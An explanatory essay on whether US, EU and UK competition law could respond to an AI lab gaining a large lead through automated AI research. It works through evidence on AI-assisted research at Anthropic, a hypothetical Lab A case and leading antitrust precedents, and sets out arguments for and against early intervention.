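# Can competition law respond when a lead in AI comes from automated research?

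## The problem and the legal rules it turns on

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, protects rivalry between firms. It forbids certain agreements between companies, certain conduct by companies with great market power, and mergers that would leave buyers with too little choice. In most countries it does not forbid a company from being large or far ahead of its rivals. Governments have used these rules against companies in oil, telephones, software and internet search, and each time they were challenging a purchase, a contract or a business practice.

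Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now use those models for part of the research that produces the next ones. If this speeds up one lab's progress enough, the lab could gain a very large lead without buying a rival or shutting one out. No authority or private plaintiff has yet brought a case over a lead gained this way, so any answer about what the law could do has to come from statutes, older cases and what is known about the labs.

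### How automated research could widen a lead

In automated AI research, AI systems do some or all of the work of building better AI systems. The *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026 describes how a stronger system could take on more of this research, which would then produce a still stronger system.

The loop works through internal deployment, meaning a lab's use of its own models inside the company, including unreleased ones. Once staff finish a model, they use it to write training code, repair failed jobs and run experiments. The lab then runs more experiments each week, so its next model comes sooner or is better, and that model can take over a larger share of the work. A rival with a weaker model gets less help at each step. This is unusual among industries because a lab's best product is also one of its research tools. Having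 the best car, for example, does not help a carmaker design its next one faster.

Two things limit how quickly automated AI research can speed itself up. Experiments need computing power, which does not grow just because the researchers work faster, and the whole process can go no faster than the steps that still depend on people.

The fullest account from inside a lab is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark for the company's Anthropic Institute. By May 2026, Claude, the company's family of models, wrote more than 80% of the code that staff merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say this almost certainly overstates the gain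 in productivity, because counting lines measures quantity, not quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on the research teams, the median respondent guessed that AI had raised their output about fourfold, though Favaro and Clark expect the true figure was somewhat lower.

Anthropic also gives each new model a small training program and asks it to make the program run faster. The average speedup was about threefold in May 2025 and about 52-fold in April 2026; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. There is less evidence on the models' judgment, and people still chose the problems to work on. The company collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour, asked its models what they would have done next, and had a separate copy of Claude judge the answers. The best model's suggestion was judged better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At another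 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls for lack of a new idea or of chips and electricity. In the second, the gains compound while people still set directions and judge results, which is where they think the evidence points. In the third, AI systems design and build their own successors without human help. They call this full recursive self-improvement and write, "We are not there yet." The difference between the last two matters less for competition law than for safety, because a lab could leave its rivals behind with people still in charge of the agenda, provided its gains compound and theirs do not.

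Newer figures show the share of automated work rising quickly. Anthropic announced in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from about 1% in March, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report. Claude collaborated on more than 90% of the work and was fully autonomous in none of it. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on the main internal platform at a time. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) explains the method. Staff drew about 15,000 tasks from July's internal records and grouped them into 542 categories. Claude then studied how each kind of task was done, and a separate Claude model rated its level of automation. Because Anthropic's own model graded the company's work, the 26% is best read as a sign of the direction of change.

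In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave an outside estimate of the effect on speed. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one on Anthropic's version of an index that merges many benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain.

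The public cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That explanation would interest a competition lawyer because it means the company thinks rivals could use knowledge of how it automates research to catch up.

There is also evidence that AI agents are still poor at the inventive part of research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempts reached 15% of the human technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This does not contradict METR's findings, because Owen and Bye tested what agents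 can invent alone, while METR measured a company in which people have the ideas and agents do much of the rest.

There is also disagreement about how much progress speeds up when staff work faster. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the overall pace would take roughly ten times the productivity boost it observes. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is very sceptical of this and guesses that staff working about five times as fast would be enough. Anthropic has since changed its position. In its share-sale filing, quoted in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company says that it "may imminently meet" its internal threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly a doubling of pace plausibly due to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reads the METR report as showing that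 the company has already crossed that threshold.

A doubling at one lab is therefore a fair, though contestable, assumption. Whether it will last or compound is much less clear. The most extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report based on an expert workshop and published by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

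### Lab A

In a hypothetical case, Lab A starts three months ahead of its nearest rival, Lab B. Modest leads like this are familiar in the industry. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found four companies within 25 points of one another in March 2026 on a leaderboard where people vote between models' answers. Under the usual chess rating formula, a 25-point gap means voters would prefer the leader's answer about 53% or 54% of the time.

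Lab A's automated researchers then double its pace, while Lab B's pace stays the same. If progress is measured in months of work at the old pace, Lab B advances by *t* after *t* months and Lab A by 2*t*, so the lead is 3 + *t*, or 15 months after one year and 27 after two. If the true multiple is 1.4, the lead grows by only 0.4 months each month and is just under eight months after a year. The result is very sensitive to this multiple, which METR could estimate only roughly. It depends just as much on Lab B's pace staying the same, which many economists would not expect.

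The size of the lead also depends on whether it is measured by how long ago the leader passed the follower's current level or by how long the follower will need to reach the leader's. At the end of the first year, Lab B is at a level Lab A passed seven and a half months earlier, but it will need 15 months to reach Lab A's current level because it moves at half Lab A's speed. Comparisons of released models usually give the first figure, which understates how long the follower will need when the leader is accelerating.

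The example assumes that Lab A's conduct is otherwise blameless. It buys no rival and no stake in one. It rents computing power from suppliers who remain free to serve anyone, and it signs no exclusive contracts with customers, cloud companies or chip makers. It sells some of its models and keeps others for its own research. Real labs have more complicated contracts and investments, which may give the authorities more grounds to act.

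### The three branches of competition law

The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom divide competition law in the same way, although their statutes differ in age and wording.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements between firms | Sherman Act (1890), Section 1 | Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, Article 101 | Competition Act 1998, Chapter I |
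| Conduct by a dominant firm | Sherman Act, Section 2 | Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, Article 102 | Competition Act 1998, Chapter II |
| Mergers and acquisitions | Clayton Act (1914), Section 7 | Merger Regulation (2004) | Enterprise Act 2002, Part 3 |
| Main public enforcers | Justice Department, Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general | European Commission, national authorities | Competition and Markets Authority |

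The rules on agreements apply when two or more independent firms coordinate in a way that restricts competition. The clearest example is a cartel, in which competitors fix prices or share out customers. Courts condemn cartels without examining their effects. For other arrangements, such as a supplier's promise to deal with only one buyer, they weigh the harm against any benefit. Cartels carry the harshest penalties in competition law. In the United States, the Justice Department can prosecute them as crimes, and individuals face up to ten years in prison. The UK has a cartel offence with a maximum sentence of five years. The European Commission has no criminal powers, but it can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, and the UK authority can do the same.

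The rules on dominant firms concern what one company does by itself. American law uses the term monopoly power and European and British law use dominance, but both mean roughly the power to raise prices, lower quality or exclude rivals without losing the market. Courts measure this power within a relevant market, the set of products that buyers treat as substitutes. Having such power is not illegal in itself. In the United States, the offence of monopolization also requires exclusionary conduct, which means keeping rivals out other than by offering a better or cheaper product. For example, a manufacturer might pay every large retailer to refuse a competitor's goods. Article 102 and Chapter II forbid the "abuse" of a dominant position, a broader term that covers both exclusion and exploitation, such as charging customers unfair prices.

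Merger control is the official review of mergers and acquisitions, usually before they are completed, and it relies on predicting their effects. In the US, Section 7 of the Clayton Act bars an acquisition whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", so the authorities can act before any harm occurs. Companies must notify the American agencies or the European Commission of large deals and wait to complete them during the review. Notification in the UK is generally voluntary, but the Competition and Markets Authority can investigate deals it was not notified of and can undo completed ones. In all three places the outcome may be clearance, prohibition, or approval on condition that the buyer sell part of the business.

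The United States, the EU and the UK differ more in who decides a case than in the rules they apply. The US Justice Department has to sue and persuade a federal judge. The Federal Trade Commission can also go to court, or it can bring a case before its own administrative judge, and it has its own statute against unfair methods of competition. The European Commission investigates a company and rules on the case itself, and the company can appeal to the EU's courts in Luxembourg. The UK authority works similarly, with appeals to a specialist court, the Competition Appeal Tribunal. Private parties can sue in all three jurisdictions, but the incentive is strongest in the United States, where a successful plaintiff recovers three times its loss.

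Remedies against a dominant firm follow the same division. In a civil case brought by the government, an American court issues an injunction rather than a fine. The injunction may order the company to stop a practice, deal with its rivals on stated terms or, at the extreme, sell part of itself. The European Commission can fine the company and order it to change its conduct, or its structure if nothing milder would work. These remedies all require a violation, but the UK authority can also conduct a market investigation, which lets it examine a whole market and order changes without finding that anyone broke the law.

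### Applying the rules to Lab A

An agreement needs at least two parties, but the research that produces Lab A's lead involves only one. The lab's staff, subsidiaries and thousands of AI agents belong to a single enterprise, so even close coordination among them is not an agreement. The US Supreme Court held in *Copperweld* (1984) that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other under Section 1, and EU law also treats a corporate group as one economic unit. The rules on agreements do in principle cover the lab's contracts with outsiders, but its suppliers and customers stay free to deal with Lab B, and an ordinary purchase of computing power does not restrain anyone.

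Merger control does not apply because there is no deal to review. Lab A has not acquired a company, shares in one or a rival's assets. If it had gained the same 15-month lead by buying Lab B's best research team together with its models, the authorities could have intervened beforehand, based on a forecast of harm. Internal growth faces no such advance review, even where the market ends up looking the same.

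That leaves the rules on dominant firms, the only ones of the three that apply to a company acting alone and without making an acquisition. Lab A may eventually gain the market power these rules require, if buyers stop regarding Lab B's models as a substitute for its own. It does not have that power at the start, when its lead is three months, and outsiders may struggle to tell when this changes if Lab A uses its strongest models only internally. Unlawful conduct is harder to establish than market power, because Lab A has only done research, and American and European courts accept that a company may win by having the better product.

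American law also punishes an attempt to monopolize, which allows a case to start before the company has monopoly power. But in *Spectrum Sports v. McQuillan* (1993) the Supreme Court required a dangerous probability of success, a specific intent to monopolize, and the same kind of exclusionary or otherwise anticompetitive conduct that Lab A has avoided. Article 102 and Chapter II contain no offence of attempt, so the European and British authorities would have to wait until Lab A was dominant. They could then examine its prices and customer terms, even if it had never done anything to keep Lab B out.

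## The view that a lead won by research is lawful

On the simplest view, Lab A has done what competition law encourages companies to do, so courts should leave its lead alone. American judges have defended this position at length, mostly in cases about older products such as cameras and telephones. To test it, suppose the lead has already given Lab A monopoly power. The question is then whether the company acquired or kept that power unlawfully.

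### Monopoly and monopolization

The basic test comes from the Supreme Court's judgment in *United States v. Grinnell Corp.* (1966). A plaintiff must prove that the defendant has monopoly power and wilfully acquired or maintained it. Growth that results from "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident" is not wilful acquisition or maintenance. Lab A would rely on having a superior product. Its faster research makes its models better, and customers choose them for that reason.

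*Grinnell* was an easy case, so the Court did not have to decide how far the exception goes. The company controlled three alarm firms with 87% of the national business in insurer-approved alarms that report to a central station. Those firms had bought 30 others and divided territories among themselves by contract, and the largest had threatened to retaliate against companies considering entry. The word "wilful" is hard to apply, because every ambitious company means to beat its rivals. If that intent were enough for liability, the exception would protect only firms that became monopolists by accident.

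The U.S. Supreme Court removed most of that difficulty in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (*Trinko*, 2004), which held that monopoly power is unlawful only when accompanied by "an element of anticompetitive conduct". A New York law firm had complained that Verizon, the local telephone company, was slow to fill orders from rivals that used its network. A telecommunications statute required Verizon to share the network, and regulators had already penalized the company. The Court held that these failures did not amount to monopolization. The decision's limits on any duty to deal with rivals matter most for access remedies, but Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion also contains the best-known defence of lawful monopoly.

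Scalia argued that the chance to charge monopoly prices, "at least for a short period", attracts able people into business and leads them to take the risks that produce innovation. He also worried that judges would sometimes punish a company for competing well, because exclusion and hard competition can look alike, and that other companies would then compete less hard.

Both arguments apply to Lab A. It paid for computing power and failed experiments before it knew that automated research would work, and investors would have risked less if they had expected a court to take the lead away. A judge would also find it hard to decide what speed of research is too fast.

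The incentive argument is weaker for a monopoly that lasts. A lead that keeps growing, as Lab A's does, may bring investors much more profit than they needed to fund the research, while Lab B's investors may stop funding research that cannot catch up. Baker (2008), in *"Dynamic Competition" Does Not Excuse Monopolization*, disputes the link between monopoly profit and innovation on which Scalia relied. But these objections to the policy behind the rule do not give Lab B a claim under it, and the Court set no date after which a lawful monopoly becomes unlawful.

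The enforcement agencies accept the rule too. During the *Trinko* litigation, the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States and Federal Trade Commission as Amici Curiae* argued that Section 2 does not prohibit monopoly status as such. Practising lawyers still rely on Scalia's opinion, and Ostoyich, Morello and Pankey (2026), in *Duke Energy Settlement Raises Key Antitrust Questions*, call any other rule perverse. Some scholars want a different law. Lande and Zerbe (2020), in *The Sherman Act is a No-Fault Monopolization Statute*, argue that in 1890 to "monopolize" meant to acquire a monopoly, and Crane (2024), in *Antitrust After the Coming Wave*, forecasts that AI will erode the assumptions on which antitrust rests. A trial judge could not act on either idea without contradicting *Trinko*.

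### Keeping research secret

The closest American authority on secret research is *Berkey Photo, Inc. v. Eastman Kodak Company* (Kaufman, 1979), a judgment of the federal appeals court in New York. Kodak had more than 60% of US sales of simple cameras and more than 80% of film sales. In March 1972 it announced the 110 Pocket Instamatic, a much smaller camera that took a new film cartridge. Berkey Photo, a competitor, argued that Kodak should have given other camera makers the specifications early enough for them to launch at the same time. Kodak had sold Berkey the details for $60,000, but with less than two months' notice.

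The first rival 110 camera shipped around Christmas 1972. Berkey's appeared only in late 1973, and the early models had defects. A jury awarded Berkey $15.25 million for lost camera sales, a sum that American antitrust law triples, but the appeals court reversed the award. Kaufman wrote that a company may normally keep its innovations secret for as long as it wishes, and that the first firm to design a new format, "even a monopolist", has a right to the lead time that follows.

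His two main reasons were that a company that had to share its results would have less reason to pay for research, and that nobody could say in advance what the duty required. It was unclear how much detail the company would have to give and how far the research must have gone before it was ready to disclose. This uncertainty would be worse for Lab A than for Kodak, which had a finished camera and a launch date. An AI lab tries many small changes to its training methods and combines some of them in a later model, so a court would struggle to say when Lab A should tell Lab B about any one of them.

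On this authority, Lab A does not have to tell Lab B how it automates research. The same rule would protect Anthropic's redactions to METR's public report.

Lab B might argue instead that Lab A is using its power over the sale of models to gain an unfair advantage in research. Kaufman distinguished the use of monopoly power from the ordinary benefits of being a large firm with several lines of business. He treated an action as a use of power if it would have been substantially less effective for a firm without control of the market. If a lab with 5% of sales had Lab A's best model and the same computing power, its agents would write code and run experiments just as quickly, so the speed comes from the model's quality and not from control of the market. Lab A's larger revenue does buy it more computing power, but Kaufman also allowed a lawful monopolist the benefits of size, such as a large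 and efficient factory.

Lab B's argument has become harder to make since 1979. Kaufman thought a monopolist could break the law by using its power to gain an advantage in a second market, even if it was not close to monopolizing that market. In a footnote to *Trinko*, the U.S. Supreme Court required a dangerous probability that the monopolist would monopolize the second market. *Deconstructing Trinko* (2024) objects that the Court disparaged a well-accepted doctrine, but lower courts have to follow the footnote.

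Kodak's secret lasted only until the camera went on sale, when any rival could buy one and take it apart. Kodak then kept at least half of 110 camera sales until 1976, but the camera did not help it design the next one. Lab A, by contrast, can keep its strongest models off the market and use them to widen its lead, while Lab B has nothing to inspect. A court sympathetic to Lab B could confine Kaufman's rule to products on their way to market. But his reasoning does not require that limit, and the incentive argument applies to a research tool as much as to a camera.

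Kodak also lost on some points. Kaufman thought Kodak might have broken the law by refusing to sell film for rivals' camera formats, and he sent several claims back for a new trial. The court held that Kodak had violated Section 1 through a secrecy clause in a joint project with a flash-lamp maker. When the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, a dissent called the idea of a duty to disclose new products to competitors "difficult to fathom". Lab A can therefore be fairly confident that it may keep its own work secret, but it should be more careful about asking a chip maker to promise secrecy on a joint project.

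### Growing on a cost advantage

Lab A's lead will also make the lab bigger, because better models win customers and the lab needs more computing power to serve them. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Decisions* (1980) include the nearest precedent, a case about titanium dioxide, the white pigment in paint and paper. Du Pont had a process that made the pigment much more cheaply than its rivals. In 1972 it had about 30% of the market, and it planned to build enough capacity to take most of the growth in demand over the following decade. In its documents, Du Pont set a goal of 56% by 1980 and mentioned a possible 65% by 1985.

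Du Pont refused to license the process. It tried to keep prices high enough to pay for its own expansion but low enough to discourage anyone else's. When demand weakened in the mid-1970s, it went ahead with a large new plant at De Lisle, Mississippi. The FTC's staff lawyers conceded that each of these decisions was lawful by itself, but argued that together the decisions amounted to an attempt to monopolize, because the plan "made no sense unless it results in a monopoly".

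The commissioners accepted much of this account and still cleared the company. They agreed that Du Pont was on the verge of monopoly power and knew that its expansion would hold its rivals back. But its costs were lower, its plans matched its forecasts of demand, and large plants were more efficient than small ones. The staff did not show that Du Pont had priced below cost, and the commissioners did not think it had built spare capacity to deter competitors. They reasoned that a company does not have the specific intent required for an attempt merely because it foresees that reasonable and successful competition will exclude others. By the same logic, a memo in which Lab A predicts that Lab B will never catch up would be weak evidence of that intent.

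The case resembles automated research in more than the cost lead. Producers of titanium dioxide became more efficient by running large plants, so Du Pont's expansion denied its rivals the experience they needed to improve. One estimate was that they could have matched its costs in about ten years if they had expanded to a large scale. The commissioners thought it would be anomalous to stop the most efficient producer from serving new customers in order to give the others that chance. Lab B would be asking for much the same thing if it asked a court to slow Lab A down until Lab B's own models could speed up its research.

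The decision has limits as a defence for Lab A. Du Pont started with a 30% share, and the commissioners noted that a monopolist may have duties that a smaller leader does not. They also refused to consider only the benefits of efficient growth, writing that ordinary business practices can be highly exclusionary when a firm has enough power and the industry is structured in a certain way. A plaintiff could use that passage against a lab whose rivals had fallen too far behind to catch up. A federal court also would not have to follow the decision, because it came from an agency.

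### Capacity ahead of demand

The best authority against Lab A is *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), known as *Alcoa*. The New York appeals court decided it in place of the Supreme Court because too few justices could sit. Alcoa made about 90% of the new aluminium ingot sold in the United States. Judge Learned Hand held that it had monopolized the market by repeatedly adding capacity before demand arrived, so that any newcomer found Alcoa already prepared to supply the extra customers. Alcoa had not priced below cost, and Hand did not think that monopolization required it.

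Read literally, Hand's language in *Alcoa* would cover Lab A, because Lab A keeps improving its models and adding computing power before Lab B can win the next group of customers, and nobody forces it to. Hand allowed an exception for a company that had monopoly "thrust upon" it, but Lab A's lead comes from its own research, so it is hardly a passive beneficiary. But he also wrote in the same opinion that the successful competitor "must not be turned upon when he wins". Kaufman later called *Alcoa* a "litigant's wishing well", in which one can find nearly anything.

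Whether *Alcoa* covers computing power that Lab A buys ahead of need depends partly on what the lab uses it for. Servers that run models for customers are production capacity, like Alcoa's smelters, and are closer to the part of the judgment that went against the company. Chips that run experiments are an input to research. Hand dealt with inputs separately, because the government had also accused Alcoa of buying up bauxite deposits and hydroelectric sites to keep them from others. He held that these purchases were innocent if Alcoa honestly believed it would need them. He took its officials' word for this, as the FTC pointed out in the Du Pont case, even though Alcoa never fully used some of the sites. So even *Alcoa* would give Lab B little help in challenging Lab A's purchases of computing power for research.

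Suppose Lab A uses one million AI chips, expects to need two million within a year and rents two million. Hand allowed the same kind of stockpiling for bauxite. Suppose instead that Lab A rents four million while still expecting to need only two million, and its managers write that the extra chips will leave Lab B short. The deal then looks like an attempt to deny supplies to a rival, and a court could condemn it under existing law.

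Real cases would be less clear because a lab that automates research can nearly always think of more experiments to run, and so can use almost any amount of computing power. An outsider can check a forecast of demand for aluminium or pigment against customers' orders, but a lab's demand for research computing comes from its own plans. A judge would probably learn more from whether chips stood idle, and from what managers wrote at the time, than from the forecast.

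A plaintiff who complained that Lab A had bid up the price of chips would face a stricter test. In *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007), a sawmill accused a larger company of overpaying for logs to drive it out of business. The Supreme Court required proof that the high bids had left the larger company selling its products below cost, and that the company was likely to recover the losses later. Lab A could answer a rival's claim by showing that its models earn more than they cost, though the parties would argue about how much research spending to count.

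Later decisions have also narrowed what Hand said about capacity. In *Hiland Dairy v. Kroger* (1968), a federal appeals court let a supermarket chain build a dairy plant that could supply more than 20% of local demand, and treated *Alcoa* as a case about a company with 90% of its market. Kaufman concluded that in *Grinnell* the Supreme Court had apparently abandoned the "thrust upon" test. The FTC commissioners added that Hand had not addressed whether Alcoa's new plants matched its demand estimates or benefited from economies of scale, both of which counted in Du Pont's favour. A Pennsylvania court did rely on *Alcoa* in 1972 against the National Hockey League's expansion, but the league had also tied players to their clubs through restrictive contracts.

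The Supreme Court has never overruled *Alcoa*, so Lab B could still cite it. But the claim would probably fail today if it concerned only chips Lab A used and customers Lab A served. After *Trinko*, a judge would look for anticompetitive conduct, and would be unlikely to find it in a company that expands to meet its needs.

An intermediate position comes from *United Shoe Machinery* (1953), which the FTC commissioners discussed. Judge Charles Wyzanski let a monopolist escape liability if it could prove that it owed its position solely to causes such as superior skill or technological efficiency, which he said included scientific research. The original Lab A could meet even this standard, because it has no other source of power in the example. A real lab might struggle to prove that its position came solely from such causes if it also had exclusive contracts or favourable terms from an investor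 that sold computing power. United Shoe lost because its leases made it harder for customers to switch to other machines.

### Dominance in Europe and Britain

European law starts from a similar principle. In *Intel* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice said that Article 102 does not aim to stop a company from becoming dominant on its merits, or to keep less efficient competitors in the market. Lab A's lead is therefore lawful in Europe too, even if Lab B eventually has to close.

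Once a company is dominant, however, it has what the Court called in *Michelin* (1983) a "special responsibility" not to let its conduct impair genuine competition, even if it did nothing wrong to become dominant. It must therefore avoid some practices that smaller companies may use. In *Hoffmann-La Roche* (1979), for example, the Court condemned discounts that a vitamin maker gave to customers who bought all or most of their supplies from it, though a small supplier could usually have offered the same terms.

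Lab B would find little support in the case law for arguing that this responsibility obliges Lab A to slow its research or help others keep up. The Court in *Hoffmann-La Roche* described exclusionary abuse as the use of methods that differ from normal competition, and research is a normal way to compete. All the leading labs use their own models for research, so Lab A is doing what its rivals do, with better results. The special responsibility would matter more if Lab A began to offer loyalty discounts or penalize customers who also bought from Lab B.

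Article 102's examples of abuse also include limiting "technical development" to the harm of consumers. A plaintiff might argue that Lab A does this by keeping its strongest models for its own researchers. But Lab A is developing the technology, and consumers benefit when the results reach its later products. The plaintiff is really seeking access to the models, so it would have to meet the separate and demanding rules on refusals to supply.

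Europe differs most from the United States on prices. Under *Trinko*, a lawful monopolist may charge whatever customers will pay, while Article 102 lists "unfair" prices as an abuse. The leading case is *United Brands* (1978), about Chiquita bananas. Under its test, an authority first asks whether the gap between the company's costs and its price is excessive. If it is, the authority asks whether the price is unfair, either in itself or in comparison with competing products. The European Commission lost the pricing part of the case because it had not worked out what the bananas cost to supply.

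This would be harder still for an AI model. Suppose Lab A charges €10 for a fixed amount of use, and the computing power to provide it costs €2. The price is five times the running cost. If research adds €6, the full cost is €8 and the price is only 25% higher. Now suppose that half of this research spending is for the next model, as it may well be when each model helps to build its successor. The cost falls to €5, and the price is twice that. Accountants could defend any of these figures, and the authority would also have to allow something for failed experiments. It could not easily compare Lab A's price with a competitor's either, because if Lab A is dominant, no competitor sells a close substitute.

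Recent cases have mostly concerned old medicines, for which these problems are smaller. In 2021 the drug company Aspen promised the Commission that it would cut the prices of six cancer medicines by an average of 73%. Their patents had expired long before, so Aspen could not defend its high prices as a reward for recent research. The UK authority has also brought its unfair-pricing cases mainly against drug companies. A case against Lab A would be much harder to win in the first years of its lead, when it could point to recent and risky spending, than after a decade of high profits.

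A successful pricing case would help Lab A's customers, but it would not reduce Lab A's lead. The authority could examine only the models that Lab A sells, not the stronger ones it keeps for research. An order to charge less could leave Lab B worse off, because its weaker models would have to compete with cheaper ones from Lab A and it would have less money for its own research.

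## The view that rivals will catch up and intervention would do harm

Lab A's legal defence works however long its lead lasts. Some scholars argue separately that the lead will probably be short, because rivals can imitate AI models quickly, and that early government intervention may slow innovation without adding much competition. Goldstein and Salib (2026) make this argument most fully in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, which replies mainly to Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, two legal scholars who want to regulate AI companies somewhat like utilities.

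### Why a leader might not stay ahead

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two could. Railways are the usual example, because a second line between two towns costs about as much as the first and may carry no extra passengers. AI is similar in one respect, because a developer spends a great deal to train a model and very little to answer each question.

Goldstein and Salib reply that the argument holds only if the fixed cost is large compared with the market, and that in AI it is not. Their rough figures for OpenAI are $1 billion to train a leading model, $5 billion a year to run it for users, and $13 billion of revenue in 2025. On these figures, the market has room for several firms. But the figures leave out most research spending, which they think is the main reason the labs lose money. Research is also the most important cost for Lab A and Lab B.

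Goldstein and Salib's central argument is about fast followers, developers that reach the leader's earlier level soon afterwards and usually more cheaply. They rely on an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million would cost about $59 million to match after six months, $35 million after a year and $12.5 million after two years. They compare this to a railway whose track became half as expensive every eight months. The first company could not charge monopoly fares for long, because a competitor could soon build its own line for much less.

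OpenAI spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a better model, V3, for just over $5 million. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, counts 16 labs that already had models better than GPT-4 by November 2024.

Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, also opposes early intervention, but he cites an estimate of about $500 million for DeepSeek once development and infrastructure are included. Goldstein and Salib accept that the smaller figure omits research costs, but argue that anyone can now repeat the training run for about $5 million because DeepSeek has already done the research. That is true of a method DeepSeek has published, but Lab B would have to work out Lab A's methods for itself, so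 the larger figure is a better guide to its costs.

Goldstein and Salib's other reason for expecting fast followers is that extra computing power brings diminishing returns. A model's error rate falls as a power of the computing power used to train it. If the exponent is 0.05, which is close to early estimates for language models, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power has an error rate only about 12% higher. This makes it hard for a leader to get far ahead by spending more. The argument is weaker for Lab A, whose agents look for better training methods, because a better method can lower the error rate with the same computing power.

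They also doubt that having more users will keep a leader ahead. Some scholars expected users to supply data that improves the model and attracts more users, much as each new member makes a social network more useful to the others. But developers now make much of their progress through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever produced the right ones. Good problems and simulated workplaces are scarce, but engineers can build them without any customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests, however, that closed labs could pull ahead of open-weight developers by running reinforcement learning directly on user feedback. If that works well, having more users would become an advantage again.

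Finally, customers want different things. One may prefer Claude for code and another ChatGPT for mathematics, and some will pay for both, so a lab can survive without having the best model overall. This helps Lab B only while the differences in quality are fairly small. A drug company may accept a slightly worse model that is more pleasant to use, but not one that cannot do the chemistry it needs.

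### Why they would leave a monopoly alone

Even if they are wrong and one company does gain market power, Goldstein and Salib think the best response might be "nothing, at least for now". Their reason comes from the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize for work on how new products displace old ones. That work supports Scalia's point that the prospect of monopoly profit encourages innovation, but only within limits, since a company that no one could ever overtake would have little reason to keep improving.

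The length of a lead affects whether a new model is worth building. Suppose a model costs $4 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month in extra profit until followers match it. The company would not build it for a three-month lead, which brings in $3 billion, but would for a six-month lead, which brings in $6 billion. Goldstein and Salib think the industry may already be close to the best arrangement, with about four companies at the frontier and followers that take away their extra profits within months.

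People who hold this view are most opposed to having a regulator set prices and quality. They would rather have many companies make large bets, most of which will fail, than have a government choose a direction for one protected supplier, because even the leading experts disagree about which research will work. They are also sceptical of government-funded competitors, which would have to bid for the same scarce engineers and chips. But they do favour regulating AI's dangers and sharing its gains widely, and think ordinary regulation and taxes can do both.

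Barnett draws on the history of technology companies such as Nokia and BlackBerry, which once seemed unbeatable in mobile phones but collapsed after Apple released the iPhone in 2007. He compares regulators who act before any harm has appeared to the police in the film *Minority Report*, who arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. His main subject is the partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers. OpenAI may have needed Microsoft's money and computing power to enter the market and overtake Google, so blocking their partnership could have removed a competitor.

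The International Center for Law and Economics, a research organisation that is often sceptical of antitrust intervention, takes a similar view. *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line*, a post on its blog Truth on the Market, warns that threatening large technology companies over their partnerships could shield today's leading AI developers from competition. An authority could easily protect Lab A's lead in this way if it blocked a cloud company's investment that Lab B needed to keep up.

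Neither argument settles what to do about a lead that comes from research. The companies that displaced Nokia succeeded with a different kind of phone rather than by catching up with Nokia's. Lab A's models, unlike Nokia's phones, could help it find the next approach. But Owen and Bye found that agents are still poor at inventing new methods, so a rival's researchers could well have the better idea.

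### How close the followers are now

The leading labs overtook one another several times in late 2026. In early September, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 five points ahead of OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra in *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Lee, however, reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra was two points ahead overall on the capabilities index kept by Epoch AI, a research group, but three points behind in software engineering.

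Google had fallen well behind by then, but it recovered in a single release. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Google's new model level with Astra at the end of September, 23 points above Google's previous model of that class. Four weeks later a stronger Google model took first place, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic first again by mid-November, with OpenAI second. OpenAI's cheaper new model matched the September version of Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. That month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI first on a different test, one that includes recursive self-improvement tasks.

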